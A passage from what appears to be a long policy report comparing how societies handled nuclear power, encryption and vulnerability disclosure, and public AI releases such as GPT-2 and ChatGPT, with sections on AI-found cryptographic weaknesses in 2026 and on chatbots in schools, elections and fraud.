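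Mark Delucchi, a researcher at Berkeley, raised a broader objection in Grist. He said everyone already knew that coal does more harm than nuclear power, and that the important question is how much nuclear power the world should have once it stops using fossil fuels. The study doesn't answer that question, but it does answer whether Germany should have closed working reactors while it was still burning coal.

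A cautious government might still pay to avoid a disaster, so Jarvis and colleagues calculated how likely a disaster would have to be to justify the cost of the phase-out. They assumed that the phase-out closed reactors ten years early, which spreads its costs over 21 years, to 2032. At $12 billion a year, the total is about $250 billion. The highest estimate of the cost of Fukushima is $750 billion, so the closures would break even if Germany otherwise faced a one-in-three chance of such an accident. At the lowest published estimate of the phase-out's cost, €3 billion a year, the break-even chance falls to roughly one in ten.

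The actual risk was much lower. One study estimates a 50 per cent chance of a Fukushima-scale accident somewhere in the world every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4 per cent of the world's reactors, which implies a chance of 1 per cent or less over the 21 years. But a German accident could cost more than Fukushima, where the wind carried most of the radioactive material out over the Pacific. On the lowest estimate of the phase-out's cost, the closures would break even if a German accident cost about ten times as much as Fukushima.

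### Deaths per unit of electricity

Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data has also compared energy sources by the deaths they cause per terawatt-hour of electricity, from accidents and air pollution. A terawatt-hour is roughly what 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year.

| Source | Deaths per TWh |
|---|---|
| Lignite | 32.7 |
| Hard coal | 24.6 |
| Oil | 18.4 |
| Gas | 2.8 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
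| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

The nuclear figure is 433 deaths from Chernobyl plus 2,314 from Fukushima, including deaths from the evacuation, divided by the roughly 97,000 TWh that reactors had produced by 2021. Replacing 433 with IARC's 16,000 raises the rate to about 0.2 deaths per TWh, and using 93,000, the highest projection in The Ecologist, raises it to about 1. At that higher rate, nuclear power would be much more dangerous than wind or solar power, but still safer than gas and more than 20 times safer than coal, so its ranking against fossil fuels doesn't depend on how the argument about low doses is settled.

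Multiplying these rates by the extra coal, lignite and gas that Germany burned gives a rough estimate of 900 deaths a year, close to the 1,100 that Jarvis and colleagues calculated in the German study.

An average death rate doesn't show how the deaths are distributed. The hydropower figure comes mostly from the 1975 failure of the Banqiao dam in China, which killed about 171,000 people. Such accidents can also make land uninhabitable, and the death rate doesn't include lost homes or clean-up costs.

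### Why learning was slow

Carmakers and road engineers could learn from tens of thousands of fatal crashes every year. The world has only about 440 working power reactors, and there have been three major nuclear accidents since 1979. Three accidents are too few to confirm that a new design is safer than the old one.

The industry also missed warnings. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators who misread their instruments cut back the emergency cooling water. They corrected the mistake in time. An engineer at the reactor's designer wrote memos urging the company to warn other plants, but it had not done so by March 1979, when the same sequence at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted part of the core. That accident caused no known deaths. American power companies then set up an institute to share operating experience, much as aviation had begun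 doing with near misses three years earlier. At Fukushima, the plant's owner calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres. It had built the plant's defences for less than six metres, but it asked for more studies instead of raising the defences.

Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found in 2020 that later American plants of the same design tended to cost more than the first, even though companies had gained experience. New safety rules were part of the reason, and some forced builders to change plants already under construction. But more than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs such as supervising workers. After 1978 the American regulator issued no construction permit for a new power reactor until 2012, which left few chances to learn how to build them more cheaply.

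Critics blame part of the cost of nuclear power on a rule that plants must keep radiation "as low as reasonably achievable", even far below the legal limits. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, proposed removing this rule in July 2026. *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the agency would keep the no-threshold model because there is no accepted replacement. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objected that the change had no scientific basis. The agency proposes $5,200 as a reasonable amount to spend on preventing one rem of exposure to one person. At the risk IARC projects, this is about $9 million for each death avoided, so the agency would still value a life highly. It expects the change to save industry only about $9.5 million a year, although it could not estimate every saving. If that figure is right, the rule explains very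 little of the cost of nuclear power.

Accidents also changed policy in countries where no plant had failed. Italy voted against nuclear power in 1987, after Chernobyl, and had closed its last reactors by 1990. Germany does not face Japan's tsunami risk, yet 81 per cent of its residents supported phasing out nuclear power in a 2015 survey. Jarvis and colleagues suggest that people notice a nuclear accident because they can trace it to one reactor, whereas no family can show that smoke from a particular power plant caused a death.

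### Restricting weapons material

Governments have been better at restricting the material for nuclear weapons than at deciding how many reactors to allow. Natural uranium contains 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 per cent, while bombs normally use about 90 per cent. Bombs can also use plutonium, which forms in reactor fuel, but a government has to extract it chemically. A country can therefore have nuclear electricity without owning the plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium.

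The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, relies on the difference between civilian and military nuclear technology. Five states that already had nuclear weapons could keep them. The other members promised never to acquire any and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, and in return they could use civilian nuclear technology.

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. South Africa dismantled its six bombs before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the weapons they had inherited from the Soviet Union. The low number doesn't prove that the treaty worked, because states with no interest in a bomb had little reason not to sign. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in 2016 and still found that members were less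 likely to pursue weapons. American pressure also helped persuade South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their weapons programmes.

Inspectors have sometimes failed to detect or stop work that could lead to nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors until its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, after which the International Atomic Energy Agency sought wider powers to visit undeclared sites. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Iran enriched uranium to 60 per cent, which is most of the way to weapons grade, and after Israel and the United States bombed its plants in June 2025, inspectors could no longer verify where the material was.

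Nuclear knowledge has been harder to contain than uranium. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan copied designs for enrichment centrifuges while working in the Netherlands in the 1970s, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

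## Encryption and software flaws: restricting or publishing security knowledge

Encryption methods and descriptions of software flaws spread by copying, like the centrifuge designs that A. Q. Khan sold to three countries and still kept. Once someone publishes a method or a flaw, no government can take it back, and attackers learn of it at the same time as defenders. Governments, companies and researchers have disagreed for about fifty years over how much of this knowledge to release.

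### Public-key encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. In older methods both sides use the same key, so they have to exchange it safely first. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) compares this to having to meet every phone contact face to face before speaking. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way around this, in which each person has two linked keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. RSA, a version from 1977, relies on the difficulty of working out which two prime numbers were multiplied to give a large product. A computer can easily multiply 53 and 61 to get 3,233, and can easily recover them from 3,233. But when the product has 617 digits, a common size today, no publicly known method could recover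 the primes in any useful time on existing computers, and the protection lasts only as long as nobody finds a much faster method.

### American export limits

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, wanted some control over this research. In 1977 one of its employees warned the engineering society publishing it that sharing such papers with foreigners could break arms export law. Hellman presented the work anyway. In the early 1980s some researchers voluntarily agreed to send the agency their papers before publication.

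The government controlled products much more tightly. It classed strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to sell it abroad. From 1992 they could easily export software with keys of 40 bits (binary digits). Such a key has about a trillion possible values, and a computer that tries a billion a second can try them all in 18 minutes. With a 128-bit key, the same computer would need about 10²² years. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, produced a 128-bit version for Americans and a 40-bit version for everyone else. The government wanted the NSA to be able to read foreign messages, but the 40-bit keys were weak enough for others to break too. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke one in eight days using ordinary office and university computers.

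Export rules did not keep strong encryption inside the United States. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached other countries. Federal investigators spent three years examining whether he had broken the export law before prosecutors dropped the case. The rules exempted printed books, so his supporters published the program's code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned it. By 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, 167 of them strong.

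A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government, concluded in 1996 that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm, even though it would hinder some spying and policing. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the government's limits on publishing encryption code violated free speech. In January 2000 the government let companies export retail encryption products with keys of any length after a single review.

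The limits probably helped the NSA for some years. Most people use whatever encryption their browser includes, so many foreigners had weak protection even though strong products existed. But what the agency learned is secret, so nobody outside the government can weigh it against the harm to people whose messages were easier to steal.

### Export-grade encryption in 2015

Browsers and web servers had to work with the weaker foreign versions, so programmers built in the weak options, and many left them there after 2000. In March 2015 researchers in France, Spain and at Microsoft announced a flaw called FREAK. An attacker who could interfere with a connection could push many browsers and websites into using a 512-bit RSA key, the size that the old rules had allowed for export, although both sides supported stronger ones. Breaking such a key took a few hours and about $100 of rented computing.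 More than a third of the secure websites that browsers trusted still accepted these keys, including the NSA's public site.

Two months later another team announced Logjam, a similar flaw in how many sites used Diffie and Hellman's method. About 8 per cent of the most popular secure websites were vulnerable, and about four in five of the vulnerable servers relied on the same 512-bit prime number. After about a week of computing on that prime, the team could break each new connection that used it in about a minute. The team estimated that a government could do the same for a common 1,024-bit prime with hardware costing hundreds of millions of dollars, which would let it read traffic to 18 per cent of the most popular secure sites.

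Browser makers fixed both flaws within months. Nobody has shown that an attacker used either one, though an attacker who only listens to a connection leaves little trace. Lawmakers and officials in the 1990s meant to weaken foreigners' encryption, but their rule also left Americans exposed fifteen years after the government had relaxed it. The government could change the law with one announcement, but removing the weak option required work on millions of separate servers whose owners had forgotten it was there. Collingridge's dilemma applies to restrictions as well as to technologies, because people also build their systems around restrictions.

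### Whether to publish a software flaw

A vulnerability is a software mistake that lets an attacker do something the software's owner did not intend, such as read private files or take control of the computer. A patch is a change that corrects the mistake, and it protects only the people who install it. Someone who finds a vulnerability has to decide whom to tell, and when.

The case for secrecy is that publication gives attackers instructions before users can defend themselves. A patch can also help attackers, who compare the old and new versions of a program to find what changed. Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in its web server software in June 2001. A month later, a self-spreading program called Code Red used the flaw to infect about 359,000 unpatched computers in 14 hours.

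Supporters of publication reply that criminals or spies may already know about the flaw. Users who know about it can switch off the affected feature until a patch is ready. Publication also pressures the maker to fix the flaw. The maker pays for the patch, but its customers suffer most of the damage from an attack. In a 2008 model by the economist Ashish Arora, with Rahul Telang and Hao Xu, makers therefore tend to release patches later than is best for society, and a threat to publish can correct this. Immediate publication is usually worse than a deadline in the model, because users are exposed while the maker is still working on the patch.

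Coordinated disclosure follows this reasoning. The finder reports a flaw privately to the software's maker, who has a fixed time to release a patch before the finder publishes. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which handles such reports, set its limit at 45 days in 2000. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches widely used software for flaws, has allowed 90 days since 2014. Makers fixed 351 of the 376 flaws that the team reported under this deadline between 2019 and 2021. They took an average of 52 days to release a patch in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier.

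### What publication did to patches and attacks

In 2010, Arora and colleagues studied how publishing flaws affected software makers, using records from the CERT centre and SecurityFocus, a website that published vulnerabilities. Once a flaw became public, its maker was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, if makers had a 1 per cent chance each day of patching a secret flaw, half of such flaws would be patched after about 69 days. At 2.5 per cent a day, that would take about 27 days. Makers also responded faster to severe flaws, and makers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read, were faster than others.

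People who find flaws do not choose at random which ones to publish, so part of the difference could come from the kinds of flaw that became public early. But the researchers got a similar result from a second set of data, and that result would be expected if customers' anger costs a company money.

An earlier study, by Arora, Anand Nandkumar and Telang in 2006, used honeypots, decoy computers connected to the internet, to record attempts to exploit about 300 vulnerabilities in 2002 and 2003. On average, flaws that were public and had a patch attracted more attacks than secret flaws or public flaws without a patch. When a maker patched a secret flaw, attacks jumped and then gradually declined. When it patched a flaw that was already public, attacks fell at first, then slowly rose again.

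These results support both sides. Publishing a flaw leads to earlier patches, but a patch also reveals the flaw to attackers, which puts people who install it late at greater risk. The honeypots counted attempted attacks, which fail on patched computers, so more attacks need not mean more damage. The data are also more than twenty years old, and many devices now install patches automatically, which gives attackers less time to exploit a flaw after it is announced.

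Keeping a flaw secret is more useful if nobody else is likely to find it. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, examined more than 200 secret vulnerabilities and the attack tools built on them. In 2017 they estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7 per cent of such flaws each year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, who studied a different set the same year, put the rate at 15 to 20 per cent. Within five years, someone else would find about a quarter of secret flaws at the lower rate and more than half at the higher rates. Both estimates predate AI models that can find thousands of flaws, which have probably raised the rate.

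Security knowledge that is kept secret can also be stolen. The NSA reportedly knew of a flaw in Microsoft Windows for about five years and used it for spying instead of reporting it. The agency told Microsoft only after losing control of its attack tool, and Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. In April an anonymous group published the tool. In May a program called WannaCry used it to lock the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and English hospitals cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The NSA's secrecy had left Windows users exposed for years. Publication of the tool would have done even more harm if Microsoft had not released the patch first.

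### The weaknesses that AI models found in 2026

A weakness in the mathematics of an encryption method affects every product that uses the method, and no single company can patch them all. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that the company's researchers had found with an AI model. The attack was on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. According to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*, the attack made the smallest version of HAWK about 67 million times easier to break, and HAWK's designers withdrew it from the American standards process the next day. Publication did little harm because no working system relied on HAWK, and it kept a weak method from becoming a standard.

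HAWK was a candidate for post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that should withstand quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer, if built, could break RSA and similar methods, so governments were already replacing them. After the HAWK result, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted a commenter who called this a perfect time for a public codebreaking ability to appear, because people can still change which new methods they adopt.

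On 30 November Anthropic published more papers, this time about lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of the new standards. It had first shown drafts to outside cryptographers and the American government. The main attack needs a quantum computer and beats older attacks only for keys much larger than anyone uses. More than twenty cryptographers reviewed the work and advised everyone to continue moving to the new standards. By then rumours of a disaster had circulated for days. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (2026) quotes Elliot Glazer, who blamed weeks of secrecy for needless panic. Knodel's *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (2026) put more of the blame on commentators who did not wait for the papers.

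The more serious findings remained secret. On 2 December the NSA (2026) announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", and urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to move to post-quantum methods immediately. Associated Press' *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) reports that eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call, and that three American agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". A day later Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and said he expected only governments to be able to exploit it (Martin, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, 2026).

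On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the government first and consulted it on what to disclose. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, but said the new American standards did not have these weaknesses. Both companies plan to finish moving their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

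Withholding the attack methods resembles coordinated disclosure without a deadline, and a 90-day limit would make little sense. Britain gives its highest-priority systems until the end of 2030 to switch to post-quantum methods. The NSA warns that some devices cannot change the method that checks their built-in software, so their owners will have to replace the hardware. Many ordinary users will get post-quantum protection through automatic updates, and Whitehouse said that about 70 per cent of British internet traffic already has it.

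Delay in replacing weak encryption causes harm that a later patch cannot undo. The NSA reports that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to decrypt later. Switching methods protects new messages, but anyone who copied the old ones can read them once they have a working attack. Publishing the attack would let them do so sooner. Announcing only that a weakness exists gives defenders a reason to hurry without giving attackers the method, though it does tell attackers that there is something to find.

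### Whether to slow the research

VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the Trump administration also asked the labs to pause their encryption research, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. The labs had told officials that they had not broken encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the research and finish the job. WannaCry is a reason to take that fear seriously, since even the NSA failed to prevent the theft of its attack tools. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) interprets the joint statement as confirming that the two companies are still running encryption tests.

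The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues against slowing down research, though she accepts careful disclosure that allows time to prepare defences (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). People trust an encryption method because many experts have tried to break it and failed, so fewer attempts would give less reason to trust it. She also doubts that a few labs or one country can contain a mathematical discovery. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products. OpenAI and Anthropic, which cite her argument in their statement, also have commercial reasons to oppose a pause.

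Past cases support both restricting and publishing security knowledge. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had worked out public-key encryption by 1973 and kept it secret, but Diffie and Hellman independently published the idea only three years later. In 1974, IBM engineers discovered a powerful way of attacking ciphers. They kept it secret at the NSA's request and strengthened the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher that banks later used around the world, against it. Academics did not publish the method until about 1990, so secrecy gave defenders a lead of some fifteen years.

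A secret is unlikely to last that long now. Two companies found weaknesses within months of each other, although they have not said whether these were the same ones, and other labs are building similar models. Goldwasser's argument is strongest for the post-quantum standards, which the world will depend on for decades and can still change fairly easily. It is weaker for the old methods, which defenders already know they must replace. A better attack on these would tell defenders little beyond how much to hurry, and it would be more valuable to a thief.

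## GPT-2, ChatGPT and schools: adapting to public chatbots

GCHQ's head start on public-key encryption lasted about three years. In 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit research lab in San Francisco, tried to hold back its language model GPT-2, but outsiders published comparable models within about six months. A language model is a program that has learned to predict the next word of a text, and it writes by making one prediction after another. By early 2023 OpenAI was arguing that gradual public release was safer, and its chatbot, ChatGPT, had an estimated 100 million users.

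### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned), compared with 117 million in its predecessor. When researchers gave it two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it continued with a fluent news story about an invented biologist from La Paz. OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications*, published on 14 February 2019, that it would not release the full model for now, because people might use it to generate "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale".

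*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with people in AI research, describes how staff reached the decision. A senior member of OpenAI recalled wondering whether they had built "deep fakes for text", and someone urged him not to release the model before the American midterm elections of November 2018. Staff were unsure how dangerous GPT-2 was, but they expected later models to be more dangerous and wanted researchers to get used to caution before it mattered.

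OpenAI released the model in four sizes over nine months:

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Released alongside |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper and some of the code |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes, for building detectors |
| August | 774 million | A first report on misuse and a model contract for sharing with researchers |
| November | 1.5 billion | A final report and a detector |

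Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the gaps between GPT-2 releases let OpenAI study each model size before releasing the next. They also hoped the public would use the time to become a little more sceptical of what it read.

The tests gave some grounds for worry. In one group of readers, 72 per cent found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real New York Times articles, though OpenAI noted in August that a person had selected the samples. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda for their cause. But the gains in credibility shrank as the model grew. Readers scored the 355-million-parameter version at 6.07 out of 10 for credibility, the 774-million version at 6.72 and the largest at 6.91. The small final gain made OpenAI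 more willing to release the largest version.

OpenAI also watched public forums where people had organised disinformation and hate campaigns. Some users discussed misusing GPT-2, but they showed little technical understanding. Solaiman and colleagues attributed this discussion, which had died down by mid-May, to press coverage of the announcement. They found nobody writing code for spam or phishing, but said they could not see what states or sophisticated criminals were doing.

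Meanwhile other people were building their own versions, which Shevlane estimates cost $25,000 to $50,000 in computing. In June Connor Leahy, a German undergraduate, announced that he had copied the full model using about $43,000 of computing time, which Google had given him free. He planned to publish it until a safety researcher convinced him that doing so might set an important precedent, even though GPT-2 itself mattered little. Two graduate students at Brown University published a copy in August, also using free computing from Google, which wanted researchers to get used to its chips. The software company Salesforce released a slightly larger model in September. Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success that delayed malicious users by four to seven months.

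All molecular biologists reportedly complied with the 1974 pause, but few laboratories could splice genes then, and most of them depended on one funder. AI research was spread across many more organisations and had no single main funder. The papers accepted at one conference in 2020 came from nearly 500 organisations.

The delay also had a downside. Rowan Zellers, who led a team that built a similar model to study fake news, thought the greatest danger was keeping large models from researchers who could work on defences. Nobody reported a wave of machine-written fake news after November either, so the most likely reason for the lack of misuse is that GPT-2 was too unreliable to be worth misusing.

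### Access through an interface

OpenAI did not publish its next model, GPT-3. From June 2020, customers instead sent text to OpenAI's computers and received the model's reply. The company could therefore see how people used the model, add filters and close accounts, which a developer cannot do once people have downloaded a model. Shevlane regards this arrangement as the sharpest break with the scientific custom of publishing, and as the one that makes a lab most responsible for its technology's effects.

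It also made misuse easier. In 2019 Solaiman and colleagues had warned that a simple public interface for producing text would help unskilled people do harm, as an app for making fake videos had done. An interface also lets the company monitor these people, as long as the model stays on the company's computers. Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service in 2022, but the model leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

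ChatGPT extended this kind of access to the general public when it opened on 30 November 2022. The bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million users two months later.

### Iterative deployment in OpenAI's words

OpenAI explained its reasoning in February 2023. *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues that "a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that is generally smarter than humans. Releasing a series of models, each somewhat stronger than the last, would give people and governments time to understand them and write rules. It would also produce feedback, which OpenAI thought essential because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, and avoid having only one chance to get things right. This is close to Wildavsky's case for taking risks in small doses. OpenAI added that it would change course if the dangers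 of release, such as helping malicious users or speeding up an unsafe race, came to outweigh the benefits.

The doctrine assumes that the public is using something close to the best models. In 2024 Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that the models in its labs were "not that far ahead" of the free ones, a remark Willison quoted. The doctrine also assumes that each model resembles the one before. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) explains that if AI advances in small steps, lessons from one model apply to the next and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", but that those lessons may not apply after a leap. OpenAI cited its handling of GPT-2 as an example of the "outsized caution" that suits a world where AI advances in leaps.

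Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and later led OpenAI's policy research, accused the company of rewriting history. He argued that releasing GPT-2 in steps and sharing lessons at each one was already iterative deployment. The 2019 report supports him, since it describes the gaps between releases as time for others to adapt. Sam Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, partly concedes the point in *Our principles*. He calls the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced" but credits it with leading the company to iterative deployment.

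The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligent AI to be extremely dangerous, raises a different objection. Its *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* (2025) argues that OpenAI's plan for preventing a superintelligence from killing everyone rests on unproven assumptions, and that the company should have to prove them.

OpenAI's own data raise doubts about the assumption of small steps. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has published scores for how well the company's models predict the next piece of a fixed sample of code, with lower scores being better. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Models below 0.80 showed sharp jumps in mathematics and cybersecurity, and at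 about 0.76 they began regularly solving mathematical problems that had been open for years. Because some abilities appeared abruptly while the score improved gradually, experience with one model may give little warning about the next.

During 2026 OpenAI put more weight on checks before release. In September Altman said that the industry's earlier safety frameworks had focused on releasing finished models and that attention now had to shift to their development, according to Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes holding back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use and from there to the public. In OpenAI's latest statement, *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November), Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for continued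 progress but also limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Setting a limit in advance is what Wildavsky called anticipation. The company still releases models step by step, but it no longer relies mainly on release to discover dangers.

### Schools

New York City, the largest school district in the United States, blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks in January 2023, about five weeks after its release. Officials cited harm to learning and inaccurate answers. Pupils could still use the chatbot at home or on their phones, so the ban mostly affected those without their own devices. In May the schools chancellor, David Banks, lifted the ban, writing that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked the technology's potential and that pupils would need to understand it at work.

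Neither decision rested on evidence about learning, because there was hardly any. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, published by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in 2025, provides some from a randomised trial of nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. Over four sessions, pupils practised mathematics with one of two versions of GPT-4 or with only their books and notes, then took an exam without any help.

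| Group | Practice score compared with books only | Exam score compared with books only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48 per cent higher | 17 per cent lower |
| Tutor version, which gave hints and withheld answers | 127 per cent higher | No significant difference |

Pupils with the ordinary chatbot often just asked for the answer. They did not think they had learned less, and a teacher who saw only their practice marks would have thought they had learned more. The tutor version prevented the damage, but its pupils did no better in the exam than those with books. Other designs may do better. In a trial at Harvard, also published in 2025, physics students learned about twice as much from an AI tutor as from a good class, and in less time. Both trials suggest that a chatbot's design affects how much pupils learn, but a school can't control the design when a pupil has an ordinary chatbot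 at home.

Use has grown much faster than guidance. The Pew Research Center found that 13 per cent of American teenagers had used ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2023 and 26 per cent in 2024. In a Pew report of February 2026, 54 per cent had used a chatbot for schoolwork, though part of the increase comes from the question's broader wording. RAND Corporation surveys published in 2025 found that only 45 per cent of school principals had a policy or guidance on AI, and that more than 80 per cent of students said their teachers had not taught them how to use it for schoolwork.

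Many schools hoped that software would identify machine-written essays. OpenAI's earlier detector for GPT-2 caught about 95 per cent of the largest model's output, but the company thought a usable detector might need to be 99.9 per cent accurate or better. If pupils hand in 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by AI, a detector that catches 95 per cent of the AI essays and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest will flag 95 guilty pupils and 45 innocent ones. The detector that OpenAI released in January 2023 caught only 26 per cent of AI text and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human text, which in the same school would mean 26 guilty pupils and 81 innocent ones. OpenAI withdrew it after six months.

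Human markers also struggle to spot AI-written work. In a 2024 study, Peter Scarfe and colleagues secretly submitted AI-written answers to take-home exams at the University of Reading, and markers failed to flag 94 per cent of them. Some teachers have returned to handwritten exams. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that sales of blue exam booklets at one Berkeley bookshop had risen by 80 per cent in two years. This protects exams, but pupils can still have a chatbot do their homework.

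### Elections

More than 60 countries held national elections in 2024, and many commentators expected fake videos and voices to mislead voters on a large scale. In the best-known American case, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in January in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. Within three weeks the Federal Communications Commission ruled that a 1991 law against robocalls covered AI voices. It later fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the call, $6 million.

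Such cases were rarer than people had feared. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University examined 78 uses of AI in elections collected by the magazine Wired. In half of them nobody had meant to deceive, and in the rest people could have made similar content cheaply without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the election misinformation its fact-checkers rated on its platforms during major elections that year. Meta has an interest in a low figure, and its fact-checkers would miss fakes that nobody recognised. But both findings suggest that political deception had never been limited mainly by how much false content people could produce.

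Conversations with chatbots may prove more persuasive than fake videos. In experiments that Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues published in 2025, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the measured effect of television and online advertisements in earlier campaigns. The participants had agreed to talk to the chatbot, which many voters would not do. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had stopped treating persuasion as one of the severe risks it tests for before release. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company would instead restrict political campaigning with its tools and investigate influence operations. The framework's severe category covers harms that are "instantaneous or irremediable". Persuasion is gradual, but it could still do irremediable harm by changing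 the result of an election, which a country can rarely rerun.

By the American midterms of November 2026, voters also had to worry about chatbots making ordinary mistakes. A fifth of adults told AP-NORC pollsters that they had used AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, or planned to. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reports a test of seven chatbots for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good, in which 14 per cent of October's answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. The error rate was about a third for Anthropic's Claude, a quarter for Microsoft's Copilot and a tenth for ChatGPT. Anthropic said that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been off, but the non-profit got similar results on the website. Microsoft said it had since improved its answers. A voter who misses a deadline because of a wrong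 answer may never trace the mistake to the chatbot, so companies are unlikely to learn of such errors from users alone.

### Fraud

In 2019, OpenAI listed impersonation by email among its concerns. Criminals have since begun imitating voices and faces. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, joined a video call with what appeared to be the chief financial officer and several colleagues. All of them were fake, and the employee sent the criminals about $25 million.

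The FBI's report on internet crime in 2025, published in April 2026, was the first to count AI-related complaints separately. There were more than 22,000, with losses of about $890 million, roughly 4 per cent of the nearly $21 billion that Americans reported losing to all internet crime. The AI figure includes fake investment advertisements and written messages as well as cloned voices. It leaves out victims who never reported the crime or never realised the voice was artificial, and there are probably many of them. In a 2025 study by Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid, listeners who heard a real voice and its clone took them for the same person about 80 per cent of the time.

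People can protect themselves from fake voices without being able to recognise them. In July 2024 a Ferrari executive became suspicious of a caller who sounded like the company's chief executive. The executive asked which book the chief executive had recently recommended, and the caller hung up. Some families agree on a password to check who is calling, and firms can require staff to ring back on a known number before sending money.

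Britain's remedy applies whatever method the criminal uses. Since October 2024, banks have had to refund most people who are tricked into sending money, up to £85,000. The sender's and receiver's banks split the cost, so both have a reason to stop suspicious payments. The rule doesn't cover large companies such as Arup.

### AI as normal technology

Kapoor and Narayanan make the strongest general argument that societies will have time for such adjustments. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they distinguish between inventing better AI methods, building useful products, and the slow process of people and organisations changing how they work. They argue that harm and benefit come mostly from use, so how fast the methods improve matters less than how fast use spreads.

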